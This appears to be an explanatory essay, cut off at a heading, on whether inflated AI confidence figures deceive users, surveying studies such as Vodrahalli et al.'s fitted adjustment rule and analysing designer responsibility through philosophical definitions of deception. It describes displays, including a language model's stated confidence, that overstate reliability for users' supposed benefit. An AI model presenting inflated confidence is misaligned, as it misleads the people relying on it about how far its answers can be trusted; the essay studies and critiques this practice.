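# Who Deceives When an AI Confidence Display Is Adjusted: Designer, System or Interface

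## What is an adjusted confidence display, and who has a hand in it?

A decision aid is software that offers a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision, such as a program that marks suspicious skin lesions for a dermatologist or one that estimates for a bank officer how likely a borrower is to repay. Many of these aids attach a confidence figure to each recommendation so that the user can judge how much weight to give it. Engineers normally want the figure to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 60% of the answers marked 60% should turn out correct. Some researchers have explored deliberately departing from that standard. People sometimes give good advice too little weight, and showing a figure above the model's own estimate can lead them to follow the advice more often and so make better decisions.

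A person who uses an adjusted confidence display may reach a better decision while holding a false belief about how reliable the advice was. If that is deception, the obvious candidates for the deceiver are the people who chose the adjustment, the AI system that produces the figure, and the interface that frames it. The answer depends partly on the definition of deception, because some definitions depend on what the deceiver intends and others on the effect. It also depends on who does what in getting the figure onto the screen.

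### One figure, from the model to the user

Suppose an auction house gives its cataloguers a tool that classifies paintings as Baroque or Romantic. For one canvas, the model computes a 60% probability that the painting is Baroque. This is the model's estimate, its probability of being right before any adjustment. No person picks the 60%, which follows from the training data and method that engineers chose months earlier.

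A rule then turns the 60% into 80%. That deliberate change is the adjustment. The designer is whoever chose the change or the goal it serves, and may be one engineer, a team or a company. The designer's work is finished before the canvas comes up, and the software then applies the rule without anyone looking at the case.

The interface then shows the 80% as a numeral, a position on a bar, and perhaps a colour and a caption. The result, which the user sees, is the displayed confidence. Someone other than the person who wrote the rule may well have designed the screen. The auction house is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished tool in front of users. It decides what its staff are told about the tool, and it may not know that the rule exists. The user is a cataloguer who had leaned towards Romantic. She sees 80%, takes it as the chance that the tool is right, and changes her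 answer.

If the 60% was calibrated, she now overestimates the tool's chance of being right by twenty points. She has probably also improved her own odds by changing her answer, provided the 60% holds for the canvases on which she and the tool disagree. If she had seen 60%, she might well have kept her first answer.

That proviso matters because calibration is a property of averages. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) define it relative to Φ, a way of sorting cases into groups. A model f is calibrated with respect to Φ if f(x) = P(y | Φ(x)), meaning that its confidence in answer y for case x equals the average frequency of that answer in x's group. Machine-learning practice mostly groups cases by the confidence figure itself, which gives the everyday sense described above. Coarser groupings make calibration easy to achieve but nearly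 worthless. For example, a tool that returned 50% for every painting would be calibrated if the collection were split evenly between the two periods. At the other extreme, where every case forms its own group, a calibrated figure is the true probability for that case. So a calibrated 60% can be correct as an average and still leave out something relevant to a particular painting.

### The method of Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou

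Later work on adjusting the confidence figure for the user's benefit takes the idea from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou's *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They reasoned that because people use probabilities poorly, the statistically correct figure may not be the most helpful one. They fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then searched by computer for the display that would lead people who respond that way to the best final answers.

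The data came from four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. The tasks were to identify the art period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, and a person's income bracket from census details. Between 49 and 79 US participants did each task. They answered on a slider whose ends stood for the two answers and whose midpoint meant "unsure". The advice then appeared as a marker on the same slider, and participants could move their answer. Their pay rose with confidence in right answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones. The researchers told them the advice was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions.

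Participants moved the slider only about half the time, from 35% of responses on the sarcasm task to 56% on the cities task. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modeled the response in two stages. The activation stage covers whether a person changes their first answer, and the integration stage covers how far the answer moves if they do. They trained a small neural network for each stage on twelve inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agreed, and details such as age and education. Given one response that changed and one that did not, from participants outside the training data, the activation network ranked the pair correctly about 81% of the time. The networks predicted the most movement where confident advice contradicted the person's first answer.

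The adjustment itself is a rule with two parameters. Let A be the model's estimate p on the log-odds scale, A = ln(p / (1 − p)). An estimate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41 and 90% becomes 2.20; negative values mean that the model favours the other answer. The display then shows

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = sign(A) · (α|A| + β)

and neither α nor β may be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0 the estimate comes out unaltered. Alpha governs how steeply the displayed figure climbs as the estimate climbs. Beta adds a fixed amount of confidence to every recommendation, however weak. The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same, so that only its strength changes.

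Suppose α = 1 and β = 1, which are illustrative values, not the fitted ones. The adjustment then adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. An estimate of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 4.08 to 1, or 80%. An estimate of 90% goes from odds of 9 to 1 to about 24.5 to 1, or 96%.

| Model's estimate | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|
| 51% | 74% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 86% |
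| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% |

The adjustment raises the displayed confidence most for the weakest recommendations, and no recommendation appears with a confidence between 50% and 73%. A higher displayed confidence still goes with a higher estimate.

To choose α and β, the researchers minimised the expected loss of the person's final answer. For one response the quantity is

(1 − P) · L(r₁, y) + P · L(r₂, y)

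where y is the true answer, r₁ the person's first response, r₂ the response that the integration network predicts after the advice, and P the activation network's probability that the person moves at all. Both P and r₂ depend on the displayed figure, and so on α and β. L is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that stays small when someone is confident and right and grows steeply when someone is confident and wrong. Gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, then looks for the α and β that make the sum over all recorded responses as low as possible. The fitted β came out large, so the displayed figure jumps as soon as the estimate leaves 50%.

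This objective does not penalise a displayed figure for differing from the actual frequency of right answers, so the procedure sacrifices calibration wherever that helps the modelled user. People chose the form of g, the loss and whose behaviour to learn from. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the choice of loss was arbitrary and that a different loss could suit a setting where mistakes have serious consequences.

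They also work out why exaggeration could help, in a simplified setting where people either keep their answer or copy the advice exactly. Suppose a user overrates her own judgement and takes advice only if its confidence beats hers by more than ten points. She is 75% sure of one answer, and the advice is 80% confident in the other. Going by these figures she should switch, but she will do so only if the display shows more than 85%. The best display for her inflates the estimate just enough to make her switch, and leaves it unchanged where it is too weak to justify switching, roughly between 45% and 55%. For users with other biases, the best display can be an understatement.

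### How large the gains were

The researchers recruited 50 new US participants per task and showed each either the unadjusted or the adjusted advice. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, reports that accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points depending on the task. A second test applied the same fitted rule to UK participants, 50 for each of two tasks. Their final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with adjusted advice on the art task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task, or 5.2 points overall. In the pooled US and UK data, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.009), but the evidence for a gain in confidence in the correct answer was much stronger (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹).

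The conditions favoured exaggeration because the advice was more accurate than the participants. On the art task, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided participants 64%. On the sarcasm and census tasks, the advice was right 78% of the time and unaided participants 70 to 73%. When advice is much better than a person's own judgment, almost anything that makes the person defer to it will raise their score, and the gains were larger on the art and cities tasks, where the advice was best. In a small side experiment, about 25 people saw a marker that always sat near the confident end of the slider and so carried no information about confidence. Averaged over people's starting positions, their accuracy rose by 29.1 points after advice, compared with 28.5 for the fitted rule and 19.0 for the unadjusted advice. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but much of the benefit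 seems to have come from getting people to follow the advice, and less from helping them see when to follow it.

### An AI made of other people's answers

The advice in these experiments was the averaged answers of earlier participants who had worked without help. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these instead of a machine-learning model because the question sets were small. The average was less confident on harder questions, much as a decent model's output would be. It was also roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the rate of right answers) of 0.074.

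The participants had good reason to think that a machine was advising them. A survey question in the study's appendix asked whether "the AI or the average person" would do better on the task. The appendix also lists a screen about the source of the advice and a debriefing at the end. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), the companion study that supplied the tasks, reproduces its screens. One introduces an AI algorithm trained to identify the art period of a painting, with an average accuracy of around 80%, and a computer icon represents its predictions. On the debriefing page, participants learn that the advice came from earlier human labellers, not an AI model.

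The advice differed in both strength and origin from what the 2022 participants were likely to believe. The researchers discuss only the strength. They ask whether changing the confidence misleads the user and agree that it does, writing that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user". The grammatical subject is the AI, which here was an average of people's answers passed through a rule the researchers had designed. They add that they are not proposing a method for practical use, but elsewhere they call the adjustment a nudge and argue that it could be used in practice with an accurate enough model of the user.

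Other descriptions of the same act name other agents. Stanford HAI writes that Zou and colleagues altered the predictions to overstate their certainty, for instance by raising 70% to 80%. In the same article, Zou grants that an overconfident model could persuade people to make a mistake, and adds that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. These accounts of one experiment assign part of the responsibility to the AI, the researchers and the user in different sentences.

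### What later work has found

The result has not held up as a general rule. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 126 participants a similar task, recognising US cities in photographs, with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. One group saw calibrated confidence figures averaging 70%, a second saw overconfident figures averaging 80%, and a third saw underconfident figures averaging 60%. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9, 7.2 and 6.5 points respectively. Participants shown overconfident figures accepted more advice, and their rate of following the AI into error was 41%, compared with 28% for those shown calibrated figures.

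The small accuracy gap between adviser and user probably explains much of the conflict with the 2022 study. Unaided people scored about 65% on these photographs, barely worse than the adviser, so deferring to it more helped little. In the 2022 paper's simulations, the gain from adjustment fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. The displays also differed, since Li's team shifted the average confidence by a flat ten points and did not fit the shift to anyone's behaviour. Here too there was no real model, and the researchers fixed every answer and confidence score in advance.

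Only 26% of the participants who saw the overconfident display recognised it as overconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on ten practice questions. This time, 74% of those shown the overconfident AI recognised the problem. But they trusted the AI less, including the accuracy of its answers, which had not changed. Their gain of 8.0 points was statistically indistinguishable from the gain without the warning. Because participants received the warning and the feedback together, it is unclear which of them reduced trust. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a designer can disclose an adjustment and keep its benefit. Li and colleagues end by asking whether industry should permit well-intentioned manipulation of confidence at all, and who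 should be responsible for the risks.

Time may undo an adjustment even when nobody discloses it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge over 50 trials whether an AI's answer was correct, going only by its confidence, with feedback after every trial. For one group the confidence ran one unit too high on the log-odds scale, the same shift as β = 1 in the example above. That group's accuracy climbed from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with the standard display. Li and Steyvers model the learning as a correction inside the user's head:

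ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed confidence, v is how reliable the user thinks the answer is, b is a baseline of trust and w is the user's sensitivity to the displayed confidence. For any recommendation at or above 50%, this undoes g exactly when w = 1/α and b = −β/α. A user who had learned b = −1 and w = 1 would treat the tool's 80% as 60%, and the adjustment would no longer work. Many real tools give no such feedback, or give it months late, and the 2022 participants received none on individual questions. An adjusted display will probably keep its effect longest where users have the least chance to discover the adjustment.

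Other results suggest the confidence figure may matter less than either camp assumes. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. In cooperative question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

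A confidence display can be adjusted and still be calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that even a perfectly rational user can struggle to find the best policy with ordinary calibrated figures, because that policy may sometimes require more trust in a lower figure. They propose aligning the figures with the user's own confidence. Suppose the tool's 60% answers are right 70% of the time when the cataloguer is hesitant and 50% of the time when she is sure, and that she is hesitant on half of them. The plain 60% is calibrated, but showing her 70% when she is hesitant and 50% when she is sure would also be calibrated, and more useful. This is called multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of several groups at once. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes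 a test with 703 participants playing an online card game, in which processing the confidence values in this way improved the decisions. Such a display deliberately departs from the model's estimate, but a user who reads 70% as the chance of being right is not mistaken. The hard case for deception is therefore only the display whose figure is wrong when read as a chance of being right, not every display whose figure differs from the estimate.

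### Four ways to get from 60% to 80%

Designers can produce that hard case by quite different routes, and the routes differ in who knew what.

In the hand-set case, a person writes the rule. An engineer who types α = 1 and β = 1 into the code can work out what the user will see for every estimate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule of this kind. It uses a formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh chances, in which high probabilities feel lower than they are and very low ones feel higher. With the researchers' setting of the formula, a reported 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore applied an approximate inverse, which in their illustration reports an 80% chance as 90%. Participants' decisions about cancelling an outdoor activity or approving a loan followed the predictions more closely under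 this rule than under the alternatives, while the trust they reported did not change. However, the study measured agreement with the predictions, and closer agreement does not guarantee better decisions.

In the fitted case, as in the 2022 method, a person sets a goal, such as the best joint accuracy, and an optimiser finds the rule. The designer doesn't have to want or expect exaggeration. The 2022 rule, g, has only two parameters, so anyone can plot its curve and see the inflation, as Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou did. A team that replaced g with a large neural network and checked only whether users' decisions improved could ship an exaggerated display without learning that it exaggerated.

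When a language model, a system trained to produce text, states its own confidence ("I'm fairly certain this is Baroque"), there is no separate rule to inspect. Training has shaped how the model expresses confidence, and the same system produces both the answer and that expression, so there may be no line of code at which a 60% becomes an 80%. It can even be unclear whether anybody deliberately adjusted anything. The wording still affects users. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged phrasing lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of answers without making the users more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong.

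In the reframed case, the number stays at 60%, but its label, colour or scale changes how people read it. The display might put a green "strong match" badge beside the 60%, or use a bar that ends at 65%, so that 60% nearly fills it. Every number on the screen is accurate, and the person who chose the green may never have spoken to the person who trained the model. In the 2021 companion study, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed that changing only the label and icon can affect how people respond to advice. They gave two groups identical advice, with a computer icon and an AI label for one and a person icon and a human label for the other. On the art task, people changed their answers 52.3% of the time with the AI label and 46.0% with the human label. On the sarcasm task, where most participants expected humans to do better, the figures were 34.0% and 39.8%.

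## Does the designer who chose the adjustment count as a deceiver?

In the hand-set case, an engineer decided that the auction house's tool should show 80% whenever the model's estimate is 60%, and set α = 1 and β = 1 in the code. Months later, a cataloguer saw the 80%, believed it and changed her answer. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, so on their view, whether the engineer deceived her depends on what he believed and intended when he wrote the rule.

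### How philosophers define deception

Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deceiving, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Philosophers disagree about the exact wording. James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), starts from the dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers find this too broad because it counts as deceivers both a white object that looks red in a certain light and a person who passes on a mistake in good faith. Of the replacements Mahon sets out, four are relevant to the engineer.

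- On the traditional definition, a person deceives by intentionally causing a false belief that he knows or believes to be false.
- On Thomas Carson's exact definition, x deceives y if x intentionally causes y to believe p, p is false, and x does not believe p. This catches people who have no opinion either way. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous, he has deceived her.
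- Mahon's own definition adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the other person bases the belief. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, he does not deceive him. If Andrew writes a book that claims to prove they exist, and Ben reads it and comes to believe in them, he does.
- Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count anyone who causes or allows another person to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one. Although they titled their 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive", they hold that a person can do this unintentionally.

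All of these definitions except Chisholm and Feehan's are based on intention. They all require that someone acts, that a false belief results, that the person who acted does not think the belief is true, and that this person intended to produce it.

### The engineer who writes the rule

The engineer plainly acted, and he also meets Mahon's extra requirement. A figure labelled "confidence" is evidence about how far to rely on the tool, and he arranged for it to show 80%.

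The cataloguer's false belief is that the tool has an 80% chance of being right. Her new belief about the painting may well be true, as the engineer might point out in his defence, but a person can deceive others about the evidence for a claim without deceiving them about the claim itself. A review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a speaker who wants others to believe, falsely, that there is strong and unambiguous evidence for something. The reviewer calls this attempted deception about the evidence. An inflated confidence figure closely fits that description.

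Deceiving someone, like persuading them, also requires success, so a user who ignores the figure or guesses that someone has inflated it has not been deceived. In the first experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, about a quarter of the people who saw an overconfident display recognised it as overconfident. A designer who applies the same adjustment for a thousand users therefore deceives some of them and only tries to deceive the others.

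Nobody can tell from the code alone whether the engineer was deceiving anyone. If he had checked the records and found that answers with an estimate of 60% were right 80% of the time, the same line of code would be an honest correction of an underconfident model. In the hard case, he trusts the 60%, so he believes the displayed 80% is wrong.

The engineer can't be sure that his figure is wrong for every canvas, because a calibrated 60% is an average and the tool may do much better on some kinds of painting. Mahon's entry includes a case with the same structure. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives, to make sure that Evelyn will think she sees a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake one. Alyce could not have known which rabbit Evelyn would see, but on the view that Carson's definition captures, she still deceived Evelyn. Likewise, the engineer can deceive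 without knowing which canvases make his figure false.

The remaining condition in Carson's wording is that the engineer intend the cataloguer to believe the tool is 80% likely to be right, while not believing this himself. He need not want her to be mistaken. Since he chose the 80% so that users would take it at face value, he seems to meet this condition too.

### Months earlier, and nobody in particular

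The time between the engineer's work and the cataloguer's mistake makes little difference. Andrew may finish his vampire book years before Ben opens it. Because deceiving requires success, the engineer became a deceiver only when a user believed the figure, not when he typed the parameters, and by then he may have left the company. The same is true of someone who posts a forged letter and learns only later, or never, that the recipient believed it was genuine.

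Having no particular person in mind doesn't excuse the engineer either. On the traditional definition, lying requires addressing someone, but deceiving does not. Two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone can deceive the agents by mentioning a false pick-up time to each other. Even for lying, a general audience is enough. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examples include an untruthful magazine advertisement and an untruthful email to a mailing list, and a person can also lie through a machine by entering false answers at a bank's ATM. Deceiving does not require a statement at all, so whether the engineer deceived anyone does not depend on whether the 80% counts as his own assertion.

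The engineer intends any user who gets a 60% recommendation to take it for an 80% one. He need not have a particular user in mind, just as a householder who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, need not know who the thief is. But he does not intend every mistake a user might make. If a cataloguer takes 80% to be the share of experts who would agree with the tool, she has a false belief that the engineer never meant to cause. On the intention-based definitions, he has misled her about that without deceiving her.

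### "I only wanted better decisions"

The engineer might answer that he intended only for cataloguers to classify more paintings correctly, and that their beliefs about the tool were a by-product. Philosophers distinguish what a person intends, whether as a goal or as a means to it, from what he merely foresees. A dentist who pulls a tooth foresees pain but doesn't intend it, because the pain plays no part in getting the tooth out. So whether the engineer intended the cataloguers' false beliefs depends on whether those beliefs help produce the better decisions.

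Suppose the cataloguer is 55% sure that the painting is Romantic and, like some users, switches only if the tool's confidence exceeds hers by more than ten points. She rightly switches when the tool shows 80%, but would not have switched if it had shown 60%. She switches because she believes the tool is 80% likely to be right. The engineer is therefore using her false belief as a means to his goal, and a person who chooses a means to a goal intends the means as well.

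The adjustment might instead work mainly by prompting users to reconsider. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest, based on the jump in their fitted curve, that advice may be useless to people until it is confident enough to make them reconsider. The cataloguer might then switch because she takes another look at the brushwork, and her false belief would be a side effect. A designer could test this by showing the unaltered 60% with a request to look again. If users did just as well, the false figure was unnecessary, and he would need some other reason for keeping it. If the gain disappeared, it had depended on the false belief. The 2022 experiments cannot settle the question, because they compared different confidence markers with one another.

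On some accounts, misleading users as a foreseen side effect might be enough to make the designer a deceiver. Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the listener has good reason to think him sincere. Mahon notes that, strictly speaking, such a speaker foresees the deception but does not intend it. Chisholm and Feehan's standard applies to lying, and to beliefs about what the speaker believes. If it also applied to displays, a designer who expected users to be misled could not excuse himself by saying he had a different aim.

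### Would it work if users knew?

One way to check whether an adjustment depends on a false belief is to ask what would happen if users knew the rule. The cataloguer could convert the displayed 80% back to 60%, and with her ten-point habit she would then keep her first answer, so the adjustment would no longer help her.

The Pacific Standard magazine article *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* has examples on both sides of this test. It calls the computer desktop, with its pictures of folders and a bin, perhaps the most familiar deception of all. Yet users know there are no folders inside the machine, and the pictures are just as useful to them. The article also describes a fake bus stop that a care centre in Düsseldorf put outside its building, so that patients with dementia who wander off will sit and wait there until someone invites them back inside. The bus stop works only on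 people who don't know it is fake, and the engineer's 80% resembles it more than it resembles the desktop.

Experiments on disclosure support the same conclusion, but a fall in trust after disclosure does not show that a false belief was producing the benefit. When Li, Yang and colleagues warned participants that an AI was overconfident, the participants trusted it less. However, a warning can reduce trust in honest displays too. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studies external human-machine interfaces, the displays automated vehicles use to signal to people outside them. Participants rated their trust in the interface from 0 to 10 after each trial. Those who had been told that deception was possible gave significantly lower ratings than those who had been told nothing, whether or not the interface had actually deceived them. To find out whether a false belief was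 producing the benefit, a researcher would have to compare the accuracy of users' decisions with and without knowledge of the rule.

Disclosure can also remove the deception, if it changes what users believe. The psychologist Aldert Vrij defines lying as a deliberate attempt, "without forewarning", to create a belief that the communicator thinks untrue. A cataloguer who has agreed to a scale that runs high, and reads it that way, is not deceived. But a line in the terms of service saying that confidence figures "may be optimised" would not remove the deception, because she would still take 80% to mean 80%.

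Keeping quiet about a rule can itself be deceptive. Carson argues that withholding information can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. His example, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports it, is a tax adviser who knows of a valuable exemption and doesn't mention it to her client. A figure labelled "chance that this answer is right" creates such an expectation, though an unmarked bar may not. If the engineer had hidden the 60% and displayed only the word "Baroque", Chisholm and Feehan would count that as deception because it keeps the user from a true belief. Mahon replies that someone in this position is ignorant, not mistaken. His reply does not apply to an engineer who displays a false figure.

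### Is it a nudge that corrects a misreading?

Vodrahalli and colleagues call the adjustment a nudge, which is a change in presentation that steers people without taking away any options. They argue that someone who sees a confidence of 0.7 may not fully absorb what it means, and that a different figure could help. This reply is serious because it challenges the claim that the display causes a false belief.

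If the formula that Nizri, Azaria and colleagues used is right, the accurate figure gives users the wrong impression and a suitably raised figure gives them the right one. An engineer who knew this and left an accurate 90% unadjusted would be allowing users to hold a false belief, which is deception on Chisholm and Feehan's definition. Mahon's entry describes a similar case in conversation, sometimes called an altruistic lie. A speaker who knows that his listener distrusts him says something untrue so that the listener will end up believing something true. On the traditional definition, this is not a lie, because the speaker does not intend the listener to believe what he says.

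But people also repeat numbers and calculate with them. If someone asks the cataloguer how sure the tool was, she will say 80%. Suppose the canvas is worth £100,000 if it is Baroque and £20,000 if it is Romantic, and she uses the figure to work out an expected value for the insurers. The result is £68,000 at 60% and £84,000 at 80%. Her intuitive sense of probability plays no part in that calculation, so nothing offsets the inflation. The adjusted display may have given her the right feeling about the advice, but it has also left her with a false belief about the tool's reliability, which she has passed on.

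The nudge reply also assumes that users misread the number, when many may instead trust themselves too much. The cataloguer with the ten-point habit reads 60% correctly but overrates her own judgement, so raising the figure gives her a false belief about the tool to offset a false belief about herself. The simplified example Vodrahalli and colleagues use to explain why exaggeration can help also involves a user who overrates herself, but the outcomes they report (accuracy, confidence in the right answer, and how often people moved) do not show whether their participants did the same or misread the number. To rely on the nudge reply, a designer would need to ask users how many out of a hundred answers marked 80% they expect to be right. The adjustment would have led them to a true belief if they said about 60, but not if they said 80.

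A defender of the nudge might instead accept that the adjustment causes false beliefs but deny that this makes it deception. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulations cause false beliefs without being deceptive, so causing them can't be what separates deception from manipulation. That argument could cover an interface that plays on a user's mood or attention, but it is harder to see how it covers a display where users are misled simply by believing the figure on the screen. Even if it did, the designer would face a charge of manipulation, which is not much better.

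### Deception for the user's good

The engineer meant well, and interface researchers call what he did benevolent deception. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define this as deception aimed at benefiting the user as well as the developer. They argue that the stigma attached to deception had led researchers to concentrate on eliminating malicious deception and to ignore cases where deception helps. Eytan Adar's interest began with the electronic telephone exchanges of the 1960s, which sometimes misdialled. Engineers let the call go through to the wrong number, and most callers assumed the mistake was their own and dialled again.

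The closest parallel to an adjusted confidence display comes from physical therapy. Pacific Standard reports that researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that show a patient less force than she is exerting, to help her overcome a learned sense of weakness. As with the confidence display, the designer shows a number different from the measured one and relies on the patient's false belief to get a better result. Shim and Arkin (2016), roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, call this kind of deception "other-oriented" and tested it in a study with elderly people. None of these researchers suggests that a good motive stops the behaviour from being deception.

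None of the four conditions concerns the deceiver's motive, and Mahon separates what counts as lying or deceiving from when either is wrong. White lies are still lies on the traditional definition. Some philosophers have tried to include morality in the definition, at least for lying. For Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, a lie has to violate the listener's right to exercise his own judgement. On this view, someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood does not lie, because he can presume that the friend would consent for the sake of the benefit. The engineer could make the same claim about a cataloguer who would gladly give up an accurate figure for better answers. Critics object that such definitions are lax because they excuse an act from moral censure by not counting it as a lie. It seems clearer to say that the engineer deceived the cataloguer and then to ask whether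 he was justified.

Whether the designer was justified depends partly on whether the adjustment helps users, and he may be wrong about that. People made errors more often with the overconfident figures that Li, Yang and colleagues tested than with calibrated ones. Even where the average user gains, some users switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The developer's interest matters too, since a company may sell more of a tool whose advice people follow. The designer is also harder to excuse if he could have achieved a similar gain honestly, for example with the human-aligned figures that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

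### When an optimiser finds the rule

In the fitted case, nobody typed in the 80%. The designer, here the engineer in charge of the fitting, only set the optimiser's goal. Several people in a company may each know part of what follows, but suppose she knows everything the team knows. Does she intend users to believe false figures that she never selected?

The designer intends users to believe whatever figure the tool displays, since displaying one would otherwise be pointless. She need not have a particular number in mind, just as Michael did not need to know anything about the bridge to deceive Gertrude about it. On Mahon's definition, someone who hands Ben a vampire book that another person wrote does not deceive him. The designer's case is different because no other person wrote these figures. She chose the data, the loss and the form of the rule, and the search followed from those choices.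 Whether she counts as a deceiver therefore depends mostly on what she believes about the result.

If the designer plots the fitted curve, sees that 60% has become 80% and releases it, she knows as much as the engineer who set the adjustment by hand. It no longer matters that a computer found the curve, because she has looked at it and adopted it. Vodrahalli and colleagues were in this position when they ran their later experiments, because they had already plotted their curve.

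A designer who has not looked at the curve may still expect it to exaggerate. Anyone who understands an objective that does not penalise false figures, like that of the 2022 method, can foresee that the search may choose them. But she may not know the direction, since the best display for some users understates confidence.

She could also easily check whether the figures are accurate. Fitting the rule requires recorded cases with known right answers, and she can use those to count how many of the recommendations that would appear as 80% were right. A designer who suspects the result and avoids the check so that she can keep saying she doesn't know is wilfully ignorant. She might not count as a deceiver on the traditional definition, because she has formed no belief that the figures are false, and this gives designers a reason not to check. Carson's definition does not exempt her, since she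 does not believe that the figures are true either.

The designer may instead be honestly mistaken and assume that the displayed figures are as accurate as the model's estimates, in which case none of the intention-based definitions makes her a deceiver. A designer who has never considered whether the figures are accurate is harder to classify. Read literally, Carson's belief condition covers her, because a person who has never thought about a claim does not believe it. But she can hardly intend users to take the figure as the chance of being right if she has never considered how they will take it. If she has considered that, she has also had a chance to ask whether the figure is accurate.

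The table shows how the definitions apply when a designer intends users to take the displayed figure at face value, the figure is false, and users believe it.

| What the designer thinks of the figures | Traditional definition | Carson's definition | Chisholm and Feehan's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that they are inflated | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |
| Expects that they are probably inflated | Borderline | Deceives | Deceives |
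| Suspects it, avoids checking and forms no belief | Does not deceive | Deceives | Deceives |
| Believes that they are accurate | Does not deceive | Does not deceive | Deceives |

Chisholm and Feehan's definition counts the honestly mistaken designer as a deceiver, but it also counts a designer who shows an accurate 60% to someone who misreads it. It therefore cannot distinguish people who adjust a display from people who leave it alone.

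A designer can also move from one row of the table to another after the tool is in use. Suppose she believed the figures were accurate when she released the display, but a customer then sends her records showing that answers marked 80% are right 60% of the time. Under any intention-based definition, she did not deceive the people who used the tool before that day. If she now leaves the rule running, each new user who believes the 80% figure is relying on a number she knows is false and could correct. Mahon includes an amended definition, following Chisholm and Feehan's idea of deception by omission, that covers anyone who intentionally allows another person to acquire a false belief. Under that definition, she deceives every one of those users.

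## Does the machine speak on behalf of the people behind it?

The cataloguer never deals directly with the engineer who set the adjustment. She gets the 80% figure from the tool, and it is natural to say that the tool speaks for the engineer or his company, as a press officer speaks for a president. If that is literally true, the tool takes part in the deception by giving her the false figure, and the engineer or company takes part by giving it through the tool. If it is only a figure of speech, the engineer alone deceives her, using the software to do it.

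### How a spokesperson speaks for someone else

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* describes cases in which one person or group, the principal, asserts something through another, the proxy. In March 2017, for example, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, and Obama denied it through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis. Lewis spoke the words, but they committed Obama as though he had spoken them himself. The principal may be asleep or even dead when the proxy speaks, because the statement is his as a result of arrangements he made beforehand.

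Those arrangements depend on other people. In chess, any object can serve as a rook as long as both players treat it as one, and Ludwig thinks the role of spokesperson works similarly. The principal must authorise someone to speak for him. The audience must understand the practice of speaking for another person and know that this person has the authority to do it.

Obama and Lewis are held to different standards of sincerity because they do different things. Obama is sincere if he believes the denial, while Lewis, in his role, is sincere if he believes he is saying what Obama wants him to say. Ludwig also discusses a spokesman for Richard Nixon, who denied that anyone had put a decision about a man named Fitzgerald before the president. If the denial was false and Nixon knew it, Ludwig holds, Nixon is responsible for knowingly spreading a falsehood, but nobody charges the spokesman with lying,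 even if he knew too.

### What it takes to be a proxy

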